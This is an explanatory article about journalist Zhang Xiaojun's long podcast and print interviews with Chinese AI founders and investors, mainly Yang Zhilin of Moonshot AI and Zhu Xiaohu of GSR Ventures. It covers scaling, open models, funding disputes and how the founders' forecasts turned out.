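# Zhang Xiaojun's long interviews with Chinese AI founders about AGI

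## Who Zhang Xiaojun is and how she interviews

Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺; Benita Zhang in English) is a Chinese business journalist who interviews AI founders, investors and researchers, usually for hours at a sitting. Her podcast, 张小珺Jùn｜商业访谈录 (roughly, "Business Interviews"), has run since April 2022. She has also published written interviews in Periscope (潜望), a Tencent News column. Her guests include Yang Zhilin, the founder of the start-up Moonshot AI, and Li Xiang, who runs the carmaker Li Auto. Much of the talk is about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming, what it would take to build, and whether a Chinese company should bet its money on it.

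### Career and awards

Zhang has worked for the business magazine Caijing and for Tencent News, according to her author note at the technology news site TechNode. She has written about technology giants, venture capital and what the note calls "social elites". The note has no dates, but her awards help to establish some.

The Society of Publishers in Asia (SOPA) runs a yearly competition for journalism from the region. In 2022, SOPA gave Tencent News its new Chinese-language award for technology reporting for "Across the Ruins", a story about bicycle sharing (SOPA, 2022). Tencent News won the same award two years later, according to SOPA's *Awards Finalists* (2024), for an account of how the investor Bob Xu stepped back in favor of Anna Fang, which the headline describes as the first succession in Chinese venture capital.

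Both entries list the publication but no reporter. The link to Zhang comes from her podcast's own description, which the directory Pod Engine reproduces on its page *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*. It credits her with 13 awards in China and abroad, including SOPA awards in 2022, 2023 and 2024. TechNode puts the total at "more than 10". Both stories are on subjects she covers and are very probably hers. If so, she was writing for Tencent News by 2021 and still was in 2023, since SOPA awards are for work from the previous year. The source for the 2023 award and the total of 13 is the show's own description.

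The first podcast episode appeared on 29 April 2022, so if these dates are right, she started the show while at Tencent News. Her own studio, 语言即世界 ("language is the world"), now produces it, and Pod Engine lists Zhang as the publisher.

### The industry she covers

Her guests use a few terms without explaining them. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese name for a system like the one behind ChatGPT, which learns from an enormous amount of text, and now also images and sound, and can then produce its own. Most of its knowledge comes from pre-training, the first stage of training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and adjusts its parameters slightly after each error. Pre-training needs thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and can be a young company's largest expense.

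People were persuaded to pay that bill by a regularity called a scaling law. As developers add computing power, data and parameters, the model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, L = L₀ + A·C^(−α). Here C is the computing power, L₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. With an α of 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 percent. The gain is modest but predictable, so a laboratory can use a series of cheap runs to plan a very expensive one. The curve describes only prediction error, not how much a given drop in error adds to a model's usefulness or intelligence.

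AGI, the goal of scaling, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. Her guests do not all mean the same thing by the word, and a founder who "believes in AGI" may be forecasting a technology, describing a company's mission or explaining why the company has no profits yet. Product-market fit, or PMF, is the point at which a product meets enough demand to sustain a business, and pursuing it leads to different priorities. A founder who puts scaling first will spend on training and expect products to follow, while one who puts PMF first will ask what customers pay for now and rent or borrow a model to deliver it.

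Chinese start-ups had to choose between these soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a surprising number of those that chose to train their own models are still doing so. Jing Yang, Asia bureau chief of The Information, counts seven or eight makers of language models that refuse to merge, according to the notes to Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China's AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026). They are short of advanced chips and have lower valuations than the American laboratories, but some can still raise money. Yang reported that DeepSeek, the best known abroad, raised $7.4 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. Its founder put in close to $3 billion of that, and the outside investors got no votes.

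The survivors compete hard on price. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm TechBuzz China, attributes China's cheap AI to this domestic competition, not to a plan to win export markets (Leong, 2026, *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*). The founders have also become public figures, and CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiles those of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. In a market this crowded, a founder who talks to Zhang about AGI for three hours is also addressing investors, recruits and rivals.

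### The format

The show's description gives a length of two to seven hours per conversation, which is roughly right, though Zhang's talk with Zheng Qingsheng of the investment firm Sequoia runs 103 minutes, according to StationLM's *126. 和红杉郑庆生聊* (2025). By 21 October 2026 the feed held 161 episodes, the newest numbered 155. Pod Engine calls the schedule weekly, but the average since 2022 is about one episode every ten days. Episodes come out as audio, and some also as video. The Periscope interviews are written pieces, so an editor has cut and ordered them.

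Much of the show is about AI, but not all of it. Pod Engine and StationLM's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录* together list the titles of six episodes from December 2025 to October 2026. Two are clearly about large models. Two are about robots, one with the founder of the robotics company Dyna and one with the heir to Ecovacs, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. The other two are broad conversations about business history, one with Zheng and one with the strategist Zeng Ming.

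Listening figures are harder to find. Pod Engine shows 17 ratings on Apple's American store and 33 on Spotify, but these count only people who left a score, and Spotify does not operate in China, so they are not a useful guide to the show's audience there. There is better evidence that podcasts as a whole matter in China. *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"), edited by Li Mengying (李梦颖, 2025), is a report on the public value of Chinese podcasts by Fudan University researchers and the podcast app Xiaoyuzhou. It uses AI as one of three cases, alongside the American election and a reality show about couples.

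### What she asks, and what she thinks

Zhang writes in the show's description that she hopes her interviews can keep a listener company along a lonely and unknown stretch of road and perhaps bring the destination a little closer. If they do, she writes, she feels warm. She doesn't mention AGI or set out a theory of interviewing there. The year-end episode of 24 December 2025 comes closer to a forecast in her own name. Its title describes her and the investor Li Guangmi as "prophesying" an AI war, two alliances and a third paradigm (online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it). But the title presents the forecast as a joint one, and other episode titles don't indicate her opinions. For example, the title of the episode with Zeng Ming includes the line that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably not be the big winners of the AI-native era, but puts it in quotation marks,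 which her show uses for guests' words.

Sozai's *Yao Shunyu* shows how Zhang interviews. It is an English machine transcript of a 2026 video episode with a Google DeepMind researcher, a physicist by training who had spent a year at Anthropic. He has almost the same name as another AI researcher, who was in his year at university, once worked at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at Tencent. The other Yao had already been on the show. Zhang starts by asking whether the two are friends, what each is like and how often they call each other, and for some minutes it sounds like gossip. Then she asks whether the other Yao has tried to recruit him and, when he half admits it, why he has not gone. He says that when he left Anthropic, he wanted to learn something new more than he wanted to lead a project. That is useful information about how such researchers choose employers, and a direct question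 at the start might well have got a blander answer.

She had prepared for the interview. She knew the two men were in the same year at university, and she seems to have known roughly when they last spoke on the phone, since Yao asks how she knew.

Next she asks this Yao about the other Yao's well-known claim that AI has entered its "second half". He replies that the division was never clear to him and offers a different one. People in the field, he says, now worry less about whether AI can do a task than about whether anyone has defined the task well. Zhang often tests one guest's thesis on the next without endorsing it herself. She also asks guests to explain their wording. When Yao says the leading models have drawn level "on paper", she asks what that means, and he explains that he is thinking of public benchmarks, where small gaps between scores are now mostly noise.

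Some of the best moments are admissions. When Zhang asks what separates Manus from OpenClaw, two much-discussed agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps), Yao says he has never really understood it. She also asks why the makers of both chose to sell, and whether this shows that products built on other companies' models cannot stay independent of the model companies. He sees two ways to do so. A start-up can grow fast enough to train its own model before the model companies react, as the coding company Cursor is trying to do, or it can pick a market too small for them to bother with, as he says the image generator Midjourney did. He says he would love to try for a big win himself, but would secure a small one first.

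### How the interviews reach English readers

The English versions of Zhang's interviews vary greatly in quality. The 2024 interview with Yang Zhilin has circulated in translation, but many other episodes are available in English only through machine-generated subtitles and transcripts. The Yao episode opens with a notice that its English subtitles are AI-generated and for reference only.

The worst loss is the speakers' identities. Sozai labels every line "Speaker A", so Zhang's questions run straight into Yao's answers. At one point somebody suggests that the models' capabilities have leveled out and become "homogenized, commoditized". The phrasing, with a "right?" in the middle, sounds like an interviewer trying out a conclusion. The reply is that benchmark scores have converged, but people who use the models still feel the differences, and that Claude, for example, remains the best at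 using tools. Sozai's machine-made summary still lists the commoditization of models among the interview's findings, without indicating that it may have begun as a question. The summary also lists Yao's employers as "Anthropic, Gemini, and now DeepMind", although Gemini is Google DeepMind's model, not a separate employer.

Even a careful human digest can make it hard to tell what a guest volunteered from what the interviewer had to draw out. The English newsletter China Tech Bite turned an interview from another Chinese technology podcast, Jiazi Guangnian, into a list of key takeaways under topic headings (Zhou 2026, *Conversation with a Chinese journalist*). The guest's points are clear, but the list doesn't readily show which ones the interviewer had to press for. This is a serious loss with Zhang, because her follow-up questions draw out much of what her guests say. For any claim that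 matters, the Chinese recording or a named translator's full text is the safer source.

### What long access costs

Zhang had been making long interviews for years before they became fashionable. In 2026, Chinese video platforms filled with talks of two hours or more, and critics turned on the form. The headline of China Newsweek's (中国新闻周刊) *就是让不缺曝光的名人再次镀金* (2026) comes from a complaint that video podcasts merely add prestige to celebrities who already have plenty of exposure. Yang Yi, a co-founder of the podcast company JustPod, told the magazine that platforms like these shows because they are far cheaper than variety programs and each recording also yields short clips. Xi Mengru (席梦茹, 2026), in *对谈越来越多，我们真的因此更接近他人了吗？*, writes that people who give many long interviews become practiced at telling their own stories, and the talk drifts toward quotable lines.

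Both critics are writing mainly about entertainers and television hosts. Xi's point also applies to founders, perhaps more strongly, because telling the company's story is part of their job. A long interview offers some protection, because few people have seven hours of rehearsed material. But it also gives a fluent guest more room to talk, and it doesn't make a claim about when AGI will arrive any more accurate. Yang Yi partly defends gentle interviewing by arguing that the public should form its picture of a person from many interviewers, not just one. That defense is weaker for the head of a start-up who gives few long interviews, and whose single conversation with Zhang may become the standard account.

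Zhang also depends on founders' goodwill, because her show needs them to come and to come back. She therefore has a reason to be patient where a rival reporter might be blunt. The Yao transcript shows that she can be persistent on personal and technical matters, but readers have to judge interview by interview whether she presses as hard on money or safety.

Tencent also has a conflict of interest. It published Zhang's written interviews, has invested in Moonshot AI, whose founder she interviewed in 2024 and 2025, and now employs one of her former guests as its chief AI scientist. If Tencent already held its stake when a Moonshot interview appeared, it had a financial interest in how the founder came across. If it invested later, it had no stake at the time, though a flattering interview might still have helped Moonshot raise money. The conflict is stronger for the Periscope pieces, which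 Tencent News published, than for podcast episodes from Zhang's own studio. None of this is evidence that Tencent influenced the questions or answers. The same caution applies to Li Auto's part in the Li Xiang talks.

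## Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, 2024 and 2025

Yang Zhilin was 30 or 31 when he founded Moonshot AI in March 2023 to build AGI. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, he had been first author on papers with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. When Zhang interviewed him for Periscope the next winter, Moonshot had 80 employees and one main product, the chatbot Kimi, which could read 200,000 Chinese characters at a time.

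*Moonshot's Yang Zhilin looks back to a year of LLM startup* (Zhang, 2024) presents the talk as a lightly edited full transcript. Tencent News published it on 29 February 2024. The English translation is on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, along with two interviews that Zhang did not conduct, one by the newsletter Overseas Unicorn and one from a press event that the technology outlet Aifaner attended.

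### The argument for scaling

Yang settled on language models in 2017, when engineers mostly used them to rank the guesses of speech-recognition software, and he came to see them as the only important problem in AI. A language model estimates the probability of each possible next token, a word or part of a word. He tells Zhang that language is a projection of the world, so a model of language is already a limited model of the world. In his view, if the tokens also cover images, video and everything else, the same method gives a general model of how things come about.

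He also describes next-token prediction as lossless compression, and the two tasks are mathematically the same. If a model gave probability p to the token that came next, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with an even chance takes one bit, and a token with one chance in 1,024 takes ten. The total number of bits for a whole text is the model's prediction error, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Yang believes a model that compresses well enough can explain everything in the world that has an explanation.

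As an intern at Google, he learned that any framework must be general, so that every problem fits into it, and scalable, so that more computing improves it. As an example, he told Overseas Unicorn the same month that the language model BERT scaled well enough but could not write an article at any size. Speaking to Zhang, he dismisses much other research as "detailed woodcarving" (雕花), meaning intricate designs that gain a little on one small dataset. He thinks next-token prediction plus scale is the only thing in AI that works. When Zhang asks how likely the scaling law is to fail in the end, he answers "About 0."

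Within weeks of its founding, Moonshot chose long context as its first step. Yang compares context to computer memory, which has grown by several orders of magnitude over the decades, and he expects context to grow similarly. A model with enough context could take in raw data without tokenizing it first. It could also hold a user's whole history, which he thinks will make assistants personal without retraining the model for each user. He adds that long context is of little use unless the model can reason over what it has read and stay faithful to it.

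Yang says the next two milestones are one architecture for all kinds of data and AI that keeps improving without new data from people. He expects both within two to three years, "possibly faster". By then, he says, there will be "some degree of AGI", and AI will do many of the things people at his company do today, perhaps better. This is the closest he comes to defining AGI. The timetable is bolder than it sounds, because he later tells Zhang that nobody yet knows how to combine video generation and a language model in one system.

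One night in the United States in early 2023, Yang estimated the cost of training a model and serving its users, and concluded that he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because he thought no one would believe it possible. He says he had a single month to raise a first round, because investors had not yet reacted to ChatGPT before February and by April it would have been too late. His first round fell short of the target, but two rounds in 2023 brought in nearly 2 billion yuan. Zhang reports that Alibaba led a third round in February 2024, which raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. No other Chinese large-model start-up was worth as much. Moonshot would not comment on the figures.

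### How Zhang presses him

Zhang repeatedly asks Yang about money. She tells him that some people say nobody has wanted to fund foundation models since the middle of 2023, and he replies that he closed a round in the second half of that year. She asks how he persuades investors to keep paying for what look like scientific experiments. He says that the sums are not especially large and that matching GPT-4 or Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, wouldn't cost that much; the new money is for the generations after them. He explains reasonably well where the money goes, but not how investors will get it back. When she suggests that the big technology companies will end up buying the start-ups, he says only that this isn't certain and points to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

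Zhang's best sequence begins with Zhu Xiaohu, an investor who funds only applications of large models and thinks a start-up should find its market before it spends heavily. Yang says he is thinking about how AI will change the world over ten or twenty years, while Zhu is thinking about a market in the next one or two. He also makes a more practical argument, that many companies built customer-service bots and dialogue systems, some at a decent scale, and general models made their work obsolete. He warns that a company that does only applications might be "crushed in a year", though a product can survive if its first version is already very useful and leaves little to improve, as with image generation or copywriting.

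Zhang suggests that such a company could quietly upgrade the model underneath its product, but Yang answers that it could not outdo the companies that train the largest models. When she asks about open-source models, he says they are behind and that this doesn't look temporary. When she asks why, he says anyone can contribute to ordinary open-source software, but a large model still comes from one central developer, and outsiders often lack the computing power to test their ideas. He therefore expects talent and capital to gather around closed models. He adds that it would probably be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open it, while a company that is behind might, since its model has little value anyway. Zhang had to ask four questions in a row to get this forecast, which later events have tested more than any other he made.

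Zhang quotes a recent post in which LeCun called modeling the world by generating pixels wasteful and bound to fail. Yang replies that video models compress the raw world, while text models compress human behavior, which a brain has already processed. He thinks an intelligent system will probably have to learn from both, and he doubts that a model that cannot generate can compress well. Later Zhang raises LeCun's broader doubt, that language models cannot learn true knowledge of the real world and will make more errors as they grow. Yang acknowledges the present limitations but sees no need for a new framework. In one of the few places where she makes it easy for him, Zhang then suggests that LeCun is exaggerating, and Yang agrees.

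Zhang asks Yang more bluntly whether the gap with OpenAI is widening, since Chinese companies had not caught up with GPT-4 when Sora appeared, and whether this makes him anxious. He calls the gap an objective fact but thinks it may be shrinking. He says the best Chinese companies may lead in some respects in two or three years. He won't say exactly when Moonshot will match GPT-4, but he says it should be soon.

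### Three questions about danger

Zhang speaks 111 times in the interview. Three of those turns concern the dangers of AI, and all three are among the last fifteen.

The first is about Geoffrey Hinton, the deep learning pioneer who had repeatedly called for attention to AI safety. Yang says Hinton's concern shows great confidence that the technology will keep improving, making him the opposite of LeCun. That is a reasonable remark about Hinton's view of progress, but Yang doesn't say whether Hinton is right to worry. Zhang then moves on to models making things up.

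Four turns later she asks what he would do to protect humanity if he ran the world's most successful AGI company. Yang says that some preconditions for thinking about this are missing, but that Moonshot is willing to work with others in society and to put more safety measures into its models. He names no measures, and she next asks about his goals for 2024. Near the very end she asks what he would least like to see if AGI keeps developing. He doesn't name anything, but says he is "rather optimistic" and believes AGI can help civilization reach its next stage.

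Zhang asks more than a dozen questions about Sora but follows up on none of the three. In the Overseas Unicorn interview, which appeared eight days earlier, the interviewers approached safety differently, asking about Anthropic's effort to make models explainable. Yang treated explainability as a matter of trust. He said that if a model almost never makes things up, nobody needs an explanation, because what it says is correct. This answer would satisfy someone who uses a model to look things up, but not Hinton, who worries about what a very capable system might do.

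### Kimi K2 and the 2025 conversation

Moonshot released its model Kimi K2 on the evening of 11 July 2025, according to AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*. K2 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to process each token, a design called "mixture of experts". The release announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), offers the trained parameters for anyone to download and presents K2 as a model that can take actions as well as answer questions.

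The Kimi Team's technical report, also titled *Kimi K2*, describes how the developers trained the model to act as an agent. After pre-training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, they generated a large body of synthetic data for agent tasks. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results in real and simulated environments. ChinaTalk's *Kimi K2 the open source way* quotes the analyst Nathan Lambert calling K2 the best open model available "by a clear margin".

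Zhang's second conversation with Yang is harder to use as a source. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* retells a 90-minute interview that appears to be hers, though the newsletter never names the interviewer. The main evidence is that Yang returns to an image from the 2024 talk, in which he compared running the company to driving toward snow-capped mountains without knowing what was in them. The quotations seem to come from a machine transcript, because "Claude" appears as "Cloud" and the scaling law as "scaling load". They are a fair guide to his themes but unreliable for his exact wording. The newsletter also leaves out almost all of the questions, so readers can't tell how hard she pressed him.

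The main idea is a contrast between thinking and acting. Yang says a pure reasoning model is like a brain in a tank, thinking for a long time without contact with the outside world. An agent searches, runs code, and uses the results to choose its next step. Both are ways of scaling because the model generates more tokens before it answers. But they are separate abilities, and he thinks Claude, Anthropic's model, was much stronger as an agent than as a reasoner. A later version of K2, Kimi K2 Thinking, combined the two. *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* describes it as making hundreds of tool calls in a row and thinking between them.

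Yang now calls the shortage of good training data a wall and "an objective fact". Moonshot responded in part by changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters after each error. It adopted Muon, a newer optimizer than Adam, which most developers used. Yang says a model trained with Muon learns as much from 30 trillion tokens as it would from 60 trillion with Adam. (K2 itself used about 15 trillion.) If error falls with data along the same kind of curve as with computing power, then with an exponent of 0.1, chosen only for illustration, doubling the data cuts the reducible part of the error by about 7 percent. That is a useful gain when little new data is available. Moonshot also responded by moving computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from attempts it generates itself.

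Generalization is the weak point. Coding agents improved fastest because a computer can check code automatically, but Yang calls coding only the fingertip of the hand. Lawyers and designers already use coding tools for work that isn't software, and he wants a general agent that happens to code well. He doesn't seem to have a comparably easy way to test whether a contract or design is good, and without one it is harder to reward the model for producing good ones.

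His account of AGI has also changed. In 2024 he expected some degree of it within three years. He now describes it as a direction, with no single step at which it is reached. He points out that models already beat 99 percent of people in mathematics and programming contests, but that the economy took a century to reorganize around the steam engine. He has been reading *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the physicist David Deutsch, and draws from it the idea that problems are inevitable and that people can solve them. He says the snow mountain may have no end, and he hopes it doesn't. This may well be a more accurate description of how the technology develops, but it is much harder to check than a date.

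The AI Corner reports one exchange on danger, again near the end. Asked whether AI will destroy civilization, Yang says he doesn't think so, but adds that "you can't say that there is no risk" and that "we can do a lot of things" about it. He goes a little further than in 2024, since he now plainly admits a risk. The article lists no safeguards. It then gives his view that AI magnifies human civilization, will take over most creative work and will leave people experience and love. He also discusses reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted, but in the article he applies it to managing staff, where he says he hasn't solved it.

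### How the 2024 forecasts turned out

Several of Yang's smaller predictions went wrong. He told Zhang that chip supply would not be a major bottleneck for a year or two, but Chinese model makers were still short of advanced chips in 2026. He expected the industry to consolidate, but several developers still refuse to merge. He also told her that Moonshot would run other experiments besides Kimi. Nine months later, at the press event that Aifaner attended, he said he had begun to think about concentrating on Kimi alone in February or March 2024, when her interview came out. He may have changed his mind in those weeks, or he may have kept his plans to himself.

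He was broadly right about scaling, though his reasons changed. At the same press event he said pre-training had perhaps half a generation to one generation of gains left, and he expected the next gains to come from reinforcement learning. The Huanqiu reporter Li (2026) records in *2026中关村论坛|杨植麟* that by March 2026 he was describing scaling as a contest in how efficiently a developer turns energy into intelligence, and proposing to replace parts of the standard design that had been in use for ten years. If "scaling" means that pre-training alone will keep delivering gains, the chance of failure was well above zero, and his own data wall is the evidence. If it means any way of turning more computing into better results, his "about 0" looks sound, but it is hard to think of a result that would have refuted it.

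K2 also needed much less computing than Yang had expected. He told Overseas Unicorn in February 2024 that he was confident of training at the scale of 10²⁶ operations within a year. The usual rule of thumb is that pre-training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which for K2 gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴. That is about a thirtieth of the scale he had described. Moonshot came close to the frontier without the resources Yang had thought necessary, which supports his later emphasis on efficiency more than his earlier emphasis on size.

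Yang's two milestones are partly met, and his three years run until the end of February 2027. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* describes a model that came between K2 and K3. It took in images through a separate vision encoder of 400 million parameters and still had a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, so the single architecture that takes in raw data, his first milestone, has not replaced the tokenizer. K2's reinforcement learning fits his second milestone better, though it came on top of ordinary pre-training. Context has also grown, but well short of the several orders of magnitude he foresaw. Kimi K3 can take in a million tokens, several times what Kimi could handle in 2024.

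He was most clearly wrong about open models. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, again for anyone to download. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) puts its overall ability close to that of the world's leading closed models. A city government has reason to praise a local company, but the programmer Simon Willison, who has no such reason, wrote two weeks later that K3 showed open models could stand "toe-to-toe" with closed ones (Willison, 2026).

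Yang could still defend half of what he said. He had allowed that a laggard might open its model, and in July 2025 Moonshot was behind the leading American companies, so K2 fits his rule. K3 fits it less well, because a model that close to the front is hardly worthless to its owner. His mistake came earlier in his reasoning, when he assumed that talent and capital would gather only where the model was closed. An open model can come from a well-funded company with a concentrated team, as Moonshot's did. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) puts Moonshot's value at about $3.3 billion in late 2024 and reports that it raised $2 billion at a $20 billion valuation in May 2026, ten months after opening K2.

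Building a product on someone else's open model, which Zhang raised as an option in 2024, is therefore a much better choice than Yang acknowledged, partly because of Moonshot's own work. But a company that wants to run K3 itself has to rent or buy machines that can hold the model, and its parameters alone take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

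## Zhu Xiaohu, Wang Xiaochuan and the dispute over betting on AGI

Zhu Xiaohu, the investor whose arguments Zhang had put to Yang in February 2024, soon gave her an interview too. Zhu (Allen Zhu in English) is managing partner of GSR Ventures, best known for backing the ride-hailing company Didi and the social network RedNote, as the reporter Xinmei Shen notes. Tencent News presented the interview as a "Chinese realist AIGC story" (AIGC stands for AI-generated content). The word "realist" contrasted Zhu with the founders who talked about AGI.

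### Why Zhu would not fund a model company

Zhu told Zhang he had put no money into Chinese model developers in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms’ AI*. "I believe in applications and those that can commercialise immediately," he said, whereas Chinese founders more often speak of believing in AGI. He attributed other funds' decisions to back several model developers at once to a "fear of missing out". He called Yang and Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of the model company Baichuan, "excellent technologists", but said neither had made clear to him how the business would make money.

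*What Do Two AI Titans Say About AGI, Open‑Source Models*, from Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives a fuller list of Zhu's reasons. A chatbot seems to have written the comparison, since the text still includes a remark about having double-checked both interviews. It can therefore serve as a guide to Zhu's reasoning, but not as a source for his exact words.

On this account, Zhu thought that start-ups training their own models had no data of their own and no particular use for the models, which were also much alike. He expected open models to catch up with closed ones, because technical progress would slow down and more developers would be working on the open ones. He thought AGI was at least five to ten years away. In his view, investors were paying high prices for these start-ups, which would probably end up selling themselves cheaply to a technology giant. He concluded that a fund should back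 companies that use a model to sell something now, keep their costs down and live on their own revenue.

The date of AGI matters less to this argument than it seems to. Even if AGI came in five years, several companies could have similar models, with a free one nearly as good. Competition would then push the price toward the cost of running the model, and no company would earn back what it spent on training. A model company needs a lasting advantage, and Zhu didn't see where a Chinese start-up would get one.

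The market in early 2024 gave him reason to worry. The South China Morning Post reported that China had more than 200 large models, and the government had approved just over 40 models and related applications for public use. Kai-Fu Lee, who ran the model start-up 01.AI, warned at a conference in Hong Kong that March of a "reckoning" for AI companies that failed to turn a profit (Hetzner, 2024). Within a year, 01.AI gave up training the largest models.

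### The replies to Zhu

Some people in the industry objected to the test itself. Lu Zhiwu, a professor at Renmin University who advised an AI start-up, complained that investors kept questioning him about profits and about competing with the technology giants. The investor David Liu said that funding frontier technology takes an open mind and some belief in the technology. Both remarks come from a 2023 report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, quoted in the South China Morning Post. They explain why Zhu's questions were unwelcome without answering them.

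Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gave a better answer in a mid-2024 interview with another publication, the business outlet 暗涌 (Waves). Waves asked him why DeepSeek had worked on the structure of its models when most Chinese companies copied Llama, Meta's open model. Liang said that copying Llama was reasonable for anyone who wanted to release an application quickly, but that DeepSeek was aiming at AGI and so had to find structures that got more ability out of limited resources.

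That research soon affected prices. Liang said DeepSeek had priced its V2 model slightly above cost. Zhipu, another model developer, cut the price of an entry-level model five days later, and ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship. Other large companies followed, although Liang said their costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and they were losing money. The price war supports Zhu's view that selling access to models is a poor business. But he had left out the kind of advantage DeepSeek gained, without special data or a captive market, when its researchers found a cheaper way to build the product.

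Applications have their own problem because they can't do more than the model underneath them. Baobao Algorithm Notes gives the example of chatbots that sell goods online. Real sales conversations are hard to obtain, so developers use prompts and synthetic data instead, and their prototypes stall at roughly 60 percent of the quality they want. Someone has to pay for a better model before such a product can work. Yang had warned Zhang of the opposite danger, that a better general model makes the product unnecessary.

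Zhu could reply that a fund should let others pay for the model and then invest in whoever uses it best. This is sensible for one fund, but it works only as long as someone else funds the models.

The later valuations are harder for Zhu to explain. Investors valued Moonshot at about $2.5 billion in February 2024 and $20 billion in May 2026, so a stake bought at the first price grew up to eightfold on paper, before dilution by later share issues. An investor who had put equal sums into Moonshot and seven other companies, and lost everything on the other seven, would roughly have broken even. Startups could also go public instead of selling cheaply to a giant. Zhipu had listed in Hong Kong by January 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Zhu may still be right to doubt most of the 200 models, but he had ruled out the whole category,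 and venture funds make most of their money from a few big winners.

### GSR's dispute with Yang

Zhu was not a neutral judge of Moonshot. GSR had invested in Recurrent AI, which Yang helped to found before Moonshot. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that GSR and other Recurrent investors had begun arbitration in Hong Kong. The investors reportedly argued that Yang had started Moonshot and raised money for it before getting their required consent. Later reports said they had withdrawn the case.

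The dispute became public about eight months after Zhu's first interview with Zhang, so it can't be the source of his argument, which was about all model companies. But his firm already had a history with Yang when Zhu told her that he couldn't see how Moonshot would make money. By his second interview, the firm had also been in a legal fight over Moonshot's founding. Both facts matter when using Zhu's remarks as evidence about Moonshot.

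### After DeepSeek

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On 26 January, the investor Li Guangmi held a closed-door discussion of it with dozens of researchers, investors and AI practitioners. His firm, Shixiang, published an account of the session, *A High Level Closed-Door Session Discussing DeepSeek* (2025), subtitled "Vision Trumps Technology". Investors who had asked model companies for revenue were now studying DeepSeek, which had shown little interest in revenue.

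Twelve days later Zhang released her second conversation with Zhu. Its title quotes him saying that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI. He said he would invest in DeepSeek if it raised money, and that the price mattered less than taking part. He said the question of whether AI might become conscious was part of the company's appeal.

He had little evidence about consciousness. R1 shows users its reasoning, which can read like a person thinking aloud. But the model was trained on an enormous amount of human text, much of it by people describing their own thoughts, so it would probably produce such passages whether or not it had any experience. The reasoning is better evidence of ability, which is what matters for AGI if the term means being able to do intellectual work.

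DeepSeek's R1, an open model that came close to the best closed ones, had confirmed Zhu's 2024 prediction that open models would catch up. This was awkward for him because R1 came from the kind of Chinese company he refused to fund. His offer to invest also broke his own rule about early revenue. He risked no money by making it at the time, since DeepSeek was funded by its founder's hedge fund and had no plans to raise more.

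DeepSeek completed its first funding round with outside investors in May 2026, according to The Low Down. The investors got no votes, so they were relying on Liang's judgment. In 2024, by contrast, Zhu had wanted founders to explain how they would make money.

At the 2025 Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, Zhu again told start-ups not to train foundation models, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"*. He also criticized applications as "shell wrappers" around somebody else's model. He thought lasting value came from things a rival can't copy by switching models, such as a place in a customer's daily work, special hardware or specialized data. He recommended that companies generating text or pictures work more on editing and delivery than on generation.

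GSR had by then sold its stakes in several companies making humanoid robots. Shen reports that Zhu told an interviewer the commercial path was uncertain, especially for humanoid robots, and that early-stage investors should stay away from the sector. He was applying his 2024 test to another technology that excited many investors.

### Zhu on the bubble

Zhu returned to the show in late 2025 for a third installment, about AI's feast and its bubble. One practical way to look for a bubble is to check whether users keep paying. At a conference that September, Zhu had said that many people like to try new AI products and will pay for the first month, but may have stopped by the second. Liu (2025), in *User Loyalty Is Key for AI Startups to Win Investors*, reports that he considers retention the most important thing investors look at.

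If a service keeps 60 percent of its paying users each month, fewer than 5 percent of the original users remain after six months, and the average customer pays for 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 months. At 95 percent retention, the average is 20 months. Two companies can therefore have the same first-month sales even though one's customers are worth eight times as much as the other's. A fast-growing start-up can hide low retention for a while by signing up new customers.

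This was a change from 2024, when Zhu praised applications that could make money at once. He now wanted to see whether early revenue lasted, because it might come only from curiosity. He had also become more open to AGI and had made an exception for DeepSeek, but he still thought most start-ups should leave model training to others.

### Wang Xiaochuan's middle way

Wang Xiaochuan, who had founded the search company Sogou and started Baichuan in April 2023, tried to avoid choosing between the two sides. Zhang interviewed him about large models. He wanted Baichuan to be one step slower than OpenAI on ideals and three steps faster at applying the technology. Baichuan would train its own models, which Zhu thought a waste of a start-up's money, but it would let American laboratories find out which ideas worked.

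The formula takes the American lead as given. A follower saves the cost of failed research experiments, and Wang knew from Sogou how to run a product with many users. But Baichuan still had to pay for training, and it needed a market where being early mattered more than having the best model. DeepSeek and Alibaba were soon giving away strong models, which made it harder for a company one step behind to justify training a general model at all.

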